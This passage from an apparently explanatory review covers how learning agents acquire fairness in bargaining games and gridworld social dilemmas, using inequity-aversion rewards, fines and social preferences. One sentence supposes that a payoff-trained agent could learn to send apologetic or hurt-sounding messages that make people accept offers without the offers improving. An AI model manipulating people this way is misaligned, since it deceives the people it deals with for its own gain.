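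People also offer more when more responders have to accept. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person stated an offer and the lowest offer they would accept, and the researchers then grouped the answers at random to calculate bonuses. In groups of five, the average offer was 27.9% when one acceptance was enough and 32.8% when all four responders had to accept. In groups of ten, it rose from 26.5% to 35.4%. The lowest offers people would accept changed less, and in the larger groups the difference was not statistically significant.

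The higher offers, which Santos and colleagues call fairer, are still far from an equal split. The proposer would have to offer 90% for all ten players to get the same amount. A proposer who offers 35.4% keeps 64.6%, while each of the nine responders gets 3.9%, about a sixteenth as much. Even an offer of half, the usual standard of fairness with two players, would leave the proposer with nine times as much as each responder. Stricter voting rules increase the responders' share but don't by themselves lead to equal shares.

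### Learners among fixed partners

If proposers learn from refusals to offer more, a few agents that keep refusing low offers might raise offers across a population. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) mixed learning agents with agents whose fixed strategies represented human behavior.

A small preliminary test separates the effect of a generous example from the effect of refusals. Two learners played each other and a fixed agent that always offered 4.5 out of 10 but accepted anything from 1 up. The learners soon came to offer and accept 1, even when both had started by offering 4.5. They respond to payoffs, and they keep more by offering 1 than 4.5 to a partner who will accept either. They do not imitate the fixed agents, although De Jong and colleagues call these agents good examples.

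In the main experiments, the fixed agents also refused anything below 4.5. Each learner used a single number as both its offer and its threshold. Half the learners started around 4.5 and half near zero. In each game, a learner compared the payoff from its current number with the payoff from a randomly chosen alternative and moved towards the better one. If both failed, a proposer raised its number and a responder lowered it. The agents played their neighbours in a scale-free network, where a few agents have many links and most have a few.

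In some runs the agents could also rewire the network. An agent could drop a neighbour whose number was lower than its own and link to one of that neighbour's neighbours instead. The larger the gap between the two numbers, the more likely this was. The results for 200 agents, averaged over 50 runs, were as follows:

| Share of fixed agents | Average number without rewiring | Average number with rewiring |
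|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 2.64 | 4.45 |
| 50% | 4.17 | 4.47 |
| 80% | 4.47 | 4.49 |

These averages include the fixed agents. With 30% fixed agents and no rewiring, the learners' own average works out at only about 1.8.

Without any fixed agents, offers fell almost to zero. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to the learning process, in which two agents adjusting to each other tend to lower each other's numbers. The payoffs don't counteract this decline, because agents take both roles and a population that agrees on 0.01 earns the same average of 5 per game as one that agrees on 4.5.

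The (1 − p)A(p) calculation gives a rough estimate of how many fixed agents are needed to reverse the fall. Suppose all the learners have fallen close to zero and a share f of the population is fixed. A proposer that offers almost nothing earns about 10 from each learner and nothing from the fixed agents, or 10(1 − f) on average. One that offers 4.5 earns 5.5 from everybody, which is more once f is above 45%. The estimate ignores the shape of the network, but it is consistent with the results without rewiring, where the average was much closer to 4.5 with 50% fixed agents than with 30%.

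Rewiring made a large difference. A proposer who made a low offer could now lose a partner as well as a deal. With rewiring, as few as 10% fixed agents brought the learners to about 4.5 on average. With 30% fixed agents, the population settled after about 540 games per agent, compared with about 2,800 without rewiring.

Fixed agents can have an even larger effect if the other players copy whoever earns more. The 2019 paper by Santos and colleagues models 100 players in groups of ten, where an offer passes with five acceptances and can only be 10% or 60%. Adding ten agents that always offered 60% and refused 10% brought more than 80% of the population to the same strategy in the long run. Part of this effect comes from refusals, which make low offers less profitable, and the rest comes from other players imitating the fixed agents directly.

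*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* models 100 simulated humans who copy higher earners. In the main simulations, they play about a tenth of their games against artificial agents that adapt to their partners. These agents are more likely to accept higher offers. When they propose, they estimate the lowest offer the other player will accept and offer exactly that, so players with higher minimums earn more from them.

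There are three possible outcomes, and each can arise from a wide range of starting points. The simulated humans may converge on a higher offer and a matching threshold, or they may sink to zero, as they would without the artificial agents. They may also become fair only towards the machines. In that case their thresholds rise as far as they can, so they refuse each other's offers, while their own offers settle where

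$$(1-p)\,f'(p) = f(p)$$

The simulated humans have learned the most profitable offer to make to an artificial agent, which is the offer p that maximizes (1 − p)f(p), where f(p) is the probability that the agent accepts. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* calls this outcome "unintended consequences".

For the whole population to become fairer, the artificial agents have to offset the cost of paying more to everyone else. If γ here stands for their share of the games (and not for the discount factor), the offer settles where

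$$(1-p)\,f'(p) = f(p) + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.1, the last term is 9, so acceptance has to rise very steeply with the offer. In the main simulations, the artificial agents accept an offer of 25% half the time. By the equation, their acceptance rate then has to climb from 10% to 90% between offers of roughly 21% and 29%. Even then, the population ends up offering only about a quarter of the sum. If the agents instead accept an even split half the time, the target rises and the outcome in which people are fair only to machines disappears.

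### Do people refuse unfair offers from machines?

A machine that learns from people will learn to make fair offers only if people refuse its unfair ones. People might not bother, since an algorithm has no use for the money it would lose. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* cites some evidence for this, from studies in which people showed weaker physiological signs of rejection when their partner was artificial.

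But experiments by Eng and Yam (2026), published as *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, suggest that people do consider machines capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it. According to Dolan's (2026) PsyPost article, *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, the experiments had more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to retaliate against unfair machines as often as against unfair humans.

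In one of the studies, though, participants who punished a machine felt less satisfied that justice had been done than those who punished a human. Two further studies reproduced only some of these findings, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice. This satisfaction makes no direct difference to a proposer that learns only from its payoff, because a refusal lowers that payoff by the same amount however the responder feels. It would matter if people who got little satisfaction from refusing eventually stopped. In the made-up table, replacing the strict responder with the lenient one lowers the proposer's best offer from 50 to 30, and a machine that kept learning would lower its offer accordingly.

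According to Dolan, people also felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine reacted by sounding hurt or promising to make fairer offers. If such messages also made people more willing to accept the next offer, an agent trained only on its own payoff could learn to send them without improving its offers.

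## What changes when fairness is written into the reward?

An agent that learns only from its payoff offers less if its partner will accept less. A fairness term lowers the agent's reward for an unequal split even if nobody refuses it. The best-known formula for such a term comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed it in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* to describe how people behave.

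### Envy and guilt as numbers

For two players, the formula is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

where x_i is the player's own payoff and x_j is the other player's. The envy weight α applies when the player has less, and the guilt weight β when it has more. In a larger group, the player compares itself with each of the others in turn, and the penalties are averages over those comparisons. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β below 1, since a player with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead by a dollar.

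Suppose a responder gets an offer s that is less than half of a sum of 1. If it accepts, it has s, the proposer has 1 − s, and the gap between them is 1 − 2s. The responder's utility is then s − α(1 − 2s). If it refuses, both get nothing and its utility is 0. So it accepts only if

$$s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

| α | Acceptance threshold | Utility of accepting 0.3 | Utility of accepting 0.4 |
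|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0 |

α also determines how much the proposer must lose for the responder to give up one unit. With α = 1, the proposer must lose more than two units. The responder therefore refuses an offer of 0.3, since the proposer then loses 0.7, but accepts 0.4, since refusing would take only 0.6 from the proposer. The acceptance threshold stays below half, however large α is.

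A proposer that offers s, up to half, keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. If the responder accepts, the proposer's utility is

$$(1-s) - \beta(1-2s) = (1-\beta) + (2\beta-1)\,s$$

Each unit the proposer gives away reduces its payoff by one unit and the gap by two, so giving raises its reward if β, the penalty per unit of being ahead, is above 0.5. With β = 0.6 and a pot of 1, keeping everything yields a reward of 0.4 and an even split yields 0.5. The proposer stops at half because giving more would leave it with less money and also put it behind. It would make the same offer in the Dictator Game, where the responder can't refuse.

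With an inequality penalty of β = 0.3, keeping everything gives the proposer a reward of 0.7, so it offers only what the responder's threshold requires. Despite the penalty, it behaves exactly like a selfish proposer when the responder's threshold is known.

#### What weights do people have?

To fit earlier results from the Ultimatum Game, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A selfish proposer who can't tell these people apart does best by offering a third, which 90% of them accept. Proposers with β = 0.25 offer four ninths, and those with β = 0.6 offer half. Using the shares they assumed for these three groups of proposers, the average offer is about 43%, close to the 41.5% in Schank and Miller's data. This is weak evidence for the formula, because Fehr and Schmidt picked the shares to match offers in this game.

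Later researchers estimated the weights directly. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. Those values imply an acceptance threshold of about 24% and a proposer who offers only the minimum the responder will accept. The estimates vary widely, and about 40% of those for α were zero or negative, which would mean that people don't mind being behind or even like it. Still, Fehr and Charness conclude in their review *Social Preferences* (2025) that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort.

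The formula's predictions are also too extreme in the Dictator Game. Because utility changes in a straight line with the offer, a dictator should give either nothing or exactly half. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which about 60% of dictators gave something in between, and they suggest a curved guilt term as a remedy.

### Agents that learn with the formula

De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, used this utility, under the name Homo Egualis, as the reward for learning agents. Their agents can claim any amount, so a table with one entry per action wouldn't work. Each agent is instead a continuous-action learning automaton, which stores a bell curve of possible claims with mean μ and spread σ. In every round, the agent tries out two claims, the mean itself and a random draw x from the curve, and compares the utilities they bring. It then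 shifts the mean:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \lambda \cdot \frac{u(x)-u(\mu)}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

λ is the learning rate, which de Jong and colleagues set to 0.05. If a higher claim does better than the mean, or a lower one does worse, the mean goes up. A similar rule adjusts the spread, which shrinks as the agent settles.

For example, a proposer dividing 100 might start with a mean of 50 and a spread of 5, and draw a claim of 53. With β = 0.3, keeping 50 is worth 50 and keeping 53 is worth 53 − 0.3 × 6 = 51.2. The mean rises by 0.05 × (1.2/5) × (3/5), or about 0.007. While the proposer is ahead and the responder accepts, the mean rises by an average of about 0.02 per round, so it takes roughly a thousand rounds to climb from 50 to 73.

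In the two-player Ultimatum Game, only the proposer learned. The responder had a fixed α of 0.6 and, in the version that allowed refusals, rejected any split that gave it negative utility. De Jong and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds:

| Proposer's β | Can the responder refuse? | Predicted split (proposer/responder) | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50/50 | 50.1/49.9 |
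| 0.3 | No | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.7/27.3 | 72.3/27.7 |

The agents found almost exactly the splits that Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts. De Jong and colleagues call this playing in a "human" way, but people offer more. The agent offers less because it faces a single responder with a fixed threshold, so it needs no safety margin. With Fehr and Schmidt's mix of responders, a proposer with the same β of 0.3 would do best by offering about 44%. *Human-inspired computational fairness* (De Jong and Tuyls, 2010) describes such agents as "just fair enough", which fits a proposer that offers only enough to keep its partner from rejecting the split out of envy.

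The learning rule had trouble near the threshold, where a slightly higher claim earns nothing. De Jong and colleagues saw such a drop in reward push the mean to around minus a million, so they limited the size of each step and added a second rule that lowers the claim when both attempts fail. This second rule builds in a fact about bargaining that the agent would otherwise have to learn.

With these additions, every run of the Nash Bargaining Game found a lasting solution, compared with none before, and the agents received 48.2 each on average. In this game, two agents claim shares at the same time and get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. In de Jong and colleagues' version, either agent can also veto a split that gives it negative utility.

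Fehr and Schmidt's formula would have allowed any division that gave each agent at least 27.3. The agents may have ended up so close to an even split because of how the formula affects the speed of learning. An extra unit adds 1.6 to the utility of the agent with the smaller claim, because it brings more money and reduces envy. For the agent with the larger claim, it adds only 0.7, because guilt increases. The smaller claim therefore rises more than twice as fast, and the gap closes even though neither agent has enough guilt to give anything away.

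### Fairness as a separate objective

Fehr and Schmidt's formula combines money and fairness in one number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a list of rewards, one for each goal. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this for ethical problems because it keeps the trade-offs visible. The agent still has to choose one action, so most methods combine the goals at some point, usually as a weighted sum. Ordinary single-objective algorithms can then solve the problem, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes.

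Zhang and colleagues apply this to the payoff-only Q-learning model, with the same three offers and thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.8), fixed roles, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Each agent has one Q-table for its payoff, Q_P, and another for fairness, Q_F. The fairness table learns from a reward r, which both agents receive whenever their payoffs in a round are equal. To choose an action, the agent combines the tables:

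$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q_P(s,a) + \omega\,Q_F(s,a)$$

The weight ω sets how much fairness counts in the reward. Zhang and colleagues write at one point that the reward depends only on payoff when ω = 1, but in their equations this happens when ω = 0.

Separate tables let a researcher see which goal led to a choice. Even right after an equal split, for instance, a proposer's payoff table can favour an offer of 0.3 while its fairness table changes the decision to 0.5. But each table's values are calculated as if, from the next round on, the agent will take whatever action is best for that table alone. The agent can't do this for both tables when the two goals favour different actions, so the combined estimate can differ from the reward it will receive. Learning a single table from the sum of the two rewards would avoid this.

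As r and ω increase, the share of even offers rises from about 85% to almost 100%, as you would expect from a reward for equality. More surprisingly, as ω increases from zero, a threshold of 0.5 at first becomes more common among responders. Most responders then drop to 0.3, and at still higher values of ω they go back to 0.5.

#### Why responders lower their threshold

At low ω, the responder needs the higher threshold to protect its share, as in the payoff-only model. When ω is below about 0.3, proposers tend to offer 0.3 after a round with an offer of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3.

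At moderate ω, the proposer's own fairness reward keeps its offer at half. The responder's threshold then matters only when the proposer makes a low offer by accident. The proposer chooses at random in 1% of rounds, and a third of those offers are 0.3, so this happens about once in 300 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the change in thresholds to competition between the two goals, and a short calculation from their reward rules shows where the balance should tip. If the responder accepts 0.3, it gets a payoff of 0.3 and no fairness reward, which is worth (1 − ω) × 0.3. If it refuses, it gets no payoff. But both agents then have nothing, which counts as equal, so refusing is worth ωr. The two are equal when

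$$\omega = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + r}$$

For r = 0.2, this is at ω = 0.6. The calculation fits the three cases that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, once the need for protection at low ω is taken into account:

| ω (with r = 0.2) | Value of accepting a stray 0.3 | Value of refusing it | Most common threshold in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.5, as protection against low offers |
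| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The calculation also puts the tipping point at a lower ω when r is larger, and Zhang and colleagues found that the changes do come at a lower ω. The calculation ignores later rounds, which is reasonable only when the proposer will offer half no matter what the responder does.

Responders at moderate ω accept an offer of 0.3 because, at that weight, the money is worth more than the fairness reward. Zhang and colleagues call these responders "forgiving" and compare them to people who overlook an occasional low offer from a fair partner. This gives the responders too much credit, since they can't distinguish an accidental low offer from a deliberate one. Their low threshold does them little harm because their partners rarely make low offers.

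#### When no deal counts as a fair deal

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, refusing an offer removes the penalty for inequality but earns nothing, so no deal has a utility of 0 and an even split has a utility of 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' model, by contrast, both outcomes earn the full fairness reward, and the even split is better only because of its payoff. That advantage is (1 − ω) × 0.5, which approaches 0 as ω approaches 1.

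At ω = 1, the proposer always offers half, because only that offer gives equal payoffs whatever the responder's threshold. The responder gets the same fairness reward whether it accepts or rejects half. Zhang and colleagues found that all three thresholds, including 0.8, were then about equally common. If the responder demands 0.8 in a third of rounds, a third of the 0.5 offers fail, and each player's average payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. The fairness score is still perfect, so a designer who looked only at that score would miss the loss.

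The same rule probably explains why responders go back to a threshold of 0.5 at high ω. If only successful deals could earn the fairness reward, refusing an occasional offer of 0.3 would earn nothing, while accepting it would earn something at any ω below 1. Responders whose partners reliably offer half would then have no reason to return to the higher threshold. Zhang and colleagues don't test this version, but doing so would show whether the second change comes from rewarding fairness in general or only from how they score a failed deal.

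#### A fairness reward for the responder only

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the fairness reward only to the responder. The proposer was rewarded only for its payoff, and its state was just its own previous offer. When the size and weight of the fairness reward (r and ω) were low, both agents settled on 0.3. As r and ω increased, the pair moved to an even split. The proposer learned to be fair strategically, because the fairness reward gave the responder a reason to refuse low offers.

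This experiment also helps answer a question that *Decoding fairness* left open. When neither agent's reward included fairness, the reduced view eliminated fair play, so fairness between payoff-only agents depends heavily on what the proposer can see. But the reduced view also hides whether the last offer failed, which a real proposer would remember.

### Fair every time or fair on average

A fairness term can apply to each game separately or to the average over many games, and an agent can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two players divide 10 twice, and each takes everything once. Both average 5, so the formula finds no inequality between the averages and gives each player a utility of 5. Applied to each game with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the formula gives a player 10 − 3 = 7 for the game it wins and 0 − 6 = −6 for the one it loses, an average of 0.5. Taking turns is therefore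 as good as splitting evenly when the term applies to averages, but much worse when it applies to each game. Gridworld studies such as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) fall between the two by comparing rewards smoothed over time.

A weighted sum of separate rewards can't make this distinction, because the average of a weighted sum is the same as the weighted sum of the averages. Many good games can therefore offset a few very bad ones. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) measures how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game where an agent can score more by, for example, killing harmless animals or cutting down too many trees. The paper compares four training methods, including a weighted sum and a rule that stops giving credit for the game score once the agent exceeds a set number of violations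 in an episode (one playthrough).

The methods were indistinguishable in average score and average violations, but they differed in the worst tenth of episodes. When the limit was one violation and average scores were similar, agents trained with the per-episode rule averaged 1.04 violations in those episodes, and agents trained with a weighted sum averaged 2.20. Agents trained with a third method, which adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations under the limit, averaged 1.14.

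Although these agents don't bargain and their violations aren't unequal splits, the same arithmetic applies to any weighted fairness reward, including the one in Zhang and colleagues' model. That model gives the same reward for any unequal split, so an agent that makes even offers in 95% of rounds and keeps nearly everything in the rest can have the same average fairness reward as one whose failures are all small. Fehr and Schmidt's penalty does grow with the gap, but it grows in proportion as long as the proposer stays ahead, so one gap of 0.8 adds the same total penalty as four gaps of 0.2.

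### Did the researchers just get out what they put in?

It's hard to call it a discovery when an agent rewarded for equality learns to split evenly. This objection clearly applies to some of these results. With β = 0.7, de Jong and colleagues' proposer offers half because half maximises its reward, which we can show with two lines of algebra before any training. The experiment confirms that the learning method works, but it can't explain where fairness comes from. Fehr and Schmidt themselves leave open why α and β are positive.

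The reward doesn't determine the behaviour on its own. A preference that produces even splits between two players can lead to a completely one-sided outcome when there are more. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a market game in which several proposers compete to make a deal with one responder, who can accept or reject the highest offer. They prove that the responder ends up with everything, whatever weight the players give to envy and guilt. No single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, so even one with strong envy and guilt does better by outbidding the others. In experiments with human players, run in four countries with nine proposers, offers reached that level within about five or six rounds.

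Learning agents can also settle on outcomes that the reward doesn't specify. De Jong and colleagues extended the Ultimatum Game to three players, where the first two claim a share in turn and the third gets what is left. With α = 0.6, the third player accepts anything above 15.8 out of 100. The first player could have kept more than 60 without being refused, but the agents learned to divide the money 41, 41 and 18. The first two players in effect formed an alliance against the third, raising their claims together until the third was close to refusing. After that, neither could take more unless the other took less. The exact split depends partly on the learning process, since these agents began with equal shares. When agents began from random starting points, the first player averaged 42, with more variation between runs.

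Zhang and colleagues planned only some of their results. They rewarded even offers, which became more common, but they didn't design the drop in thresholds at moderate ω, which depends on how the proposer has learned to behave. They didn't design the return to higher thresholds either, though it probably comes from their decision to reward failed deals. Researchers can test whether unplanned behaviour is a finding about bargaining or a side effect of one line in the reward function by changing that line and running the simulation again.

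Learning models describe how play changes over time, which Fehr and Schmidt say their theory does not do. Neither kind of model adds much to the idea of fairness itself. These rewards define fairness as equal payoffs, but people also react to how an unequal offer came about. In an experiment Fehr and Schmidt describe, responders had higher acceptance thresholds when the proposer chose the offer than when a random device did. A responder with a fixed α would have the same threshold in both cases.

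## Does a dislike of inequality make agents cooperate in gridworlds?

Agents that dislike inequality cooperate more than selfish agents in some gridworlds, but the reason varies by gridworld. In one, adding a guilt term to every agent's reward can lead agents to clean a river. In another, envy can protect a stock of apples, mainly because envious agents fine the others. Later experiments suggest that rewarding agents for other agents' gains raises total reward more than rewarding them for equality.

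A proposer in a bargaining game who dislikes being ahead can offer more, but no single move in a gridworld divides the apples. An agent in Clean Up that prefers a more equal outcome has to leave the orchard, walk to the river and fire its cleaning beam many times. The apples grow later, and another agent may eat them. An agent that explores at random will rarely complete these steps, so it may never discover that cleaning helps.

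Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, called such games sequential social dilemmas, where agents cooperate or defect through their policies, or overall ways of behaving. In one game, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Removing a rival earns no points but leaves more apples for the agent that fired. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and less often when they were plentiful.

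Leibo and colleagues also built a hunting game, Wolfpack. When they reduced Gathering and Wolfpack to payoff tables, both were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Yet the same change could make cooperation more likely in Gathering and less likely in Wolfpack. A payoff table therefore leaves out part of what determines whether learners cooperate.

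### Two worlds with different demands

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested inequity aversion in Clean Up and in Harvest, which closely resembles Commons Harvest. Five agents play, and any of them can fire a beam that fines another. Each fine takes 1 point from the agent that fires the beam and 50 from the target.

In Clean Up, apples stop growing once waste covers 40% of the river. Each game starts with the river just past that limit, so agents can't pick any apples until one of them cleans. Agents don't lose points for cleaning in this version, but they can't pick apples while they're at the river.

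In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving some apples uneaten so that others can grow back nearby. An apple's chance of growing back on each step is 5% if at least three others remain within two cells (an average wait of 20 steps), 2% if two remain (50 steps), 0.5% if one remains (200 steps), and zero if none do. Eating the last apple earns an agent 1 point immediately but ends regrowth in that part of the orchard. If the agent leaves the apple and waits for others to grow back, a neighbour may eat it in the meantime. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used, an apple eaten 200 steps from now is worth 13% as much as one eaten now.

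To confirm that Clean Up is a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward, so that each group had a known number of defectors and cooperators. When four other agents cooperated, an agent earned more by defecting than by cooperating. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same temptation to defect in groups of people playing Clean Up.

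### Comparing rewards over time

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but agents in a gridworld eat at different moments. If they compared payoffs one step at a time, an agent would look rich only in the instant it ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent j a running total that fades:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here r is the payoff at step t, and λ works with the discount factor γ to control how fast old payoffs fade. The agent's reward on each step is then

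$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha B_i^t - \beta A_i^t$$

where B (behind) is the average amount by which the others' totals exceed the agent's own, and A (ahead) is the average amount by which its own total exceeds theirs. In both averages, a gap in the other direction counts as zero.

The best weights in Hughes and colleagues' search were α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. The guilt weight isn't comparable to the average of 0.331 that Nunnari and Pozzi found in people, because an apple stays in the agent's running total for many steps and the agent is penalized for its lead on each of them. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of total with a combined decay of 0.975 per step. At that rate, one apple adds 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40 to the sum of the totals over time. An agent that is ahead of everyone else then loses 0.05 × 40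 = 2 points to guilt for an apple worth 1. By the same calculation, envy has an effective weight of 200. If Hughes and colleagues used a similar decay, their agents disliked inequality far more than people do.

### Guilt and cleaning

In Clean Up, groups of five agents that were penalized for earning more than others (guilt) earned a much larger total than groups of selfish agents. Penalizing agents for earning less than others (envy) had no such effect. In the groups with guilt, two of the five agents usually did most of the cleaning.

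Hughes and colleagues explain the effect of guilt with a simplified model of short-run payoffs. Suppose that a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, which is less, and that x of the N agents cooperate. Guilt lowers the defector's reward to

$$d - \beta\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}$$

This falls below c once x/N exceeds 1/β. Since x/N can't exceed 1, guilt can make cooperation worthwhile only if β is above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out for people. With the effective weight of 2 calculated above, cooperating is better once more than half the group cooperates.

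Guilt also speeds up learning because it arrives early. A guilty agent loses reward as soon as it earns more than the others. A selfish agent that never cleans loses apples only long after the choice that caused the loss, and it has to learn the connection from noisy experience. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the guilt signal, and the benefit disappeared, so the size of the penalty alone can't explain the result.

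A guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which creates apples for others, but it can also eat less. Hughes and colleagues argue that trial and error quickly leads to cleaning. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tested a harder version of Clean Up, with two agents and a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Their inequity-averse agents cleaned about as much as selfish agents. The difference was mostly that the agent that didn't clean left some apples for the one that did. Inequity-averse agents scored 0.60 for equality, on a scale where 1 means identical earnings, compared with 0.34 for selfish agents, but the total return rose only from 0.12 to 0.14 points per step.

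The two results may differ because of the group size, the learning method or the choice of weights. Whatever the reason, guilt encourages agents to narrow the gap, and whether this also produces more food depends on how they learn to do it.

Hughes and colleagues also built a small gridworld version of the Dictator Game. One agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends the uneaten ones to an agent in another room. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although this could only lower their own payoff. In a related game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples and gained nothing from it.

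### Envy and fines

In Harvest, guilt in all five agents raised the group's total only slightly. The number of apples in reach changes quickly, so an agent that is ahead hasn't necessarily overharvested. Envy worked much better, and one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the apples from dying out.

The envious agent fines the others, which can reduce the points it loses to envy. Suppose it has eaten nothing recently and a neighbour has been eating an apple every ten steps. With a decay of 0.975, the neighbour's running total averages 4, and the envious agent loses 5 points on every step as a result. If it fines the neighbour, it loses 1 point and the neighbour's total falls by 50. That total then takes about 100 steps to climb back above zero, and until it does, the envious agent has nothing to envy in that neighbour.

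The envious agent fines whoever is ahead, though nothing in its reward refers to overharvesting. In Harvest, the agent ahead has often just eaten too much, so the others learn from these fines to hold back. Delaying the envy signal removed this benefit too. In Clean Up, the envious agent fines agents in the orchard, but they can avoid the fines without going near the river.

Fines protect the orchard, but each one removes 51 points from the group's total, the value of 51 apples. Wang and colleagues' selfish agents together earned about 400 points in a whole game of Harvest, so eight fines would cancel all of it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lost huge amounts this way and compare it to wasteful punishment among people in laboratory games. Agents can also learn to punish without envy, as part of a norm that the group enforces.

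A lasting supply of apples in Harvest doesn't prove that the agents have shown restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of the game where the beam temporarily removes an agent instead of fining it. The agents ended up using the beam to keep competitors out, and the apples lasted because fewer agents were eating them.

### Equality or a larger total?

The agent's own payoff is the only part of an inequity-averse reward that favours a larger total. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) show how much this can matter in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They used Social Value Orientation, which penalises an agent for missing a target split of reward between itself and others, expressed as an angle. The target is everything for itself at 0°, equality at 45°, and everything for others at 90°.

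McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played in each game. Some populations shared a single target, and others had a mixture. The Harvest game here was a version with apples in separate patches:

| Target angles | Clean Up: total return | Clean Up: equality | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
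| All 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

Agents that aimed for equality earned almost nothing in Clean Up, probably because the angle ignores the size of the payoffs. It is 45° whether every agent earns 1 point or 100, so agents that all earn equally little already meet their target.

Agents that wanted everything to go to others produced far more but shared it very unequally. Although every agent preferred that the others eat the apples, some still had to eat them. Most agents in these populations came to work for the rest, while a few specialised in collecting the rewards.

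The mixed populations avoided this, and McKee and colleagues credit their diversity. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks in the table, because no uniform population had a target of 75°, so the comparison can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the average target. At an average of 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixed populations also earned almost nothing in Clean Up (6.3 points). McKee and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty by testing it on the 90° agents, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. Within one mixed population, though, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to go to the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the orchard to run out.

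Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to set the agents' social preferences. Each agent had a small neural network that turned everyone's running reward totals into an extra reward. When agents had their own networks and met partners at random, selection favoured selfish networks, and in Clean Up the agents did no better than agents with no social reward. In another version, all five players in a game shared one network, and networks were selected by the group's total return. These agents did as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents in both games.

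The network that evolved for Clean Up was simple. Wang and colleagues interpret it as rewarding agents when others were rewarded, which is closer to altruism than to guilt. The Harvest network was more complex, with large weights of opposite sign. Clean Up needs agents to produce something for others, so a simple preference for others' gains may be enough.

Wei and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they combined a preference for others' future earnings with a preference for equality, the return in Clean Up rose to 0.31 points per step, more than double that of the inequity-averse agents, and equality rose to 0.77. When they varied the two preferences separately, a stronger preference for others' future earnings led to more cleaning, up to a point. A stronger preference for equality spread the work and the apples more evenly but barely changed the total amount of cleaning.

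#### Rewarding both at once

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, put efficiency and equality into a single reward:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\epsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|}$$

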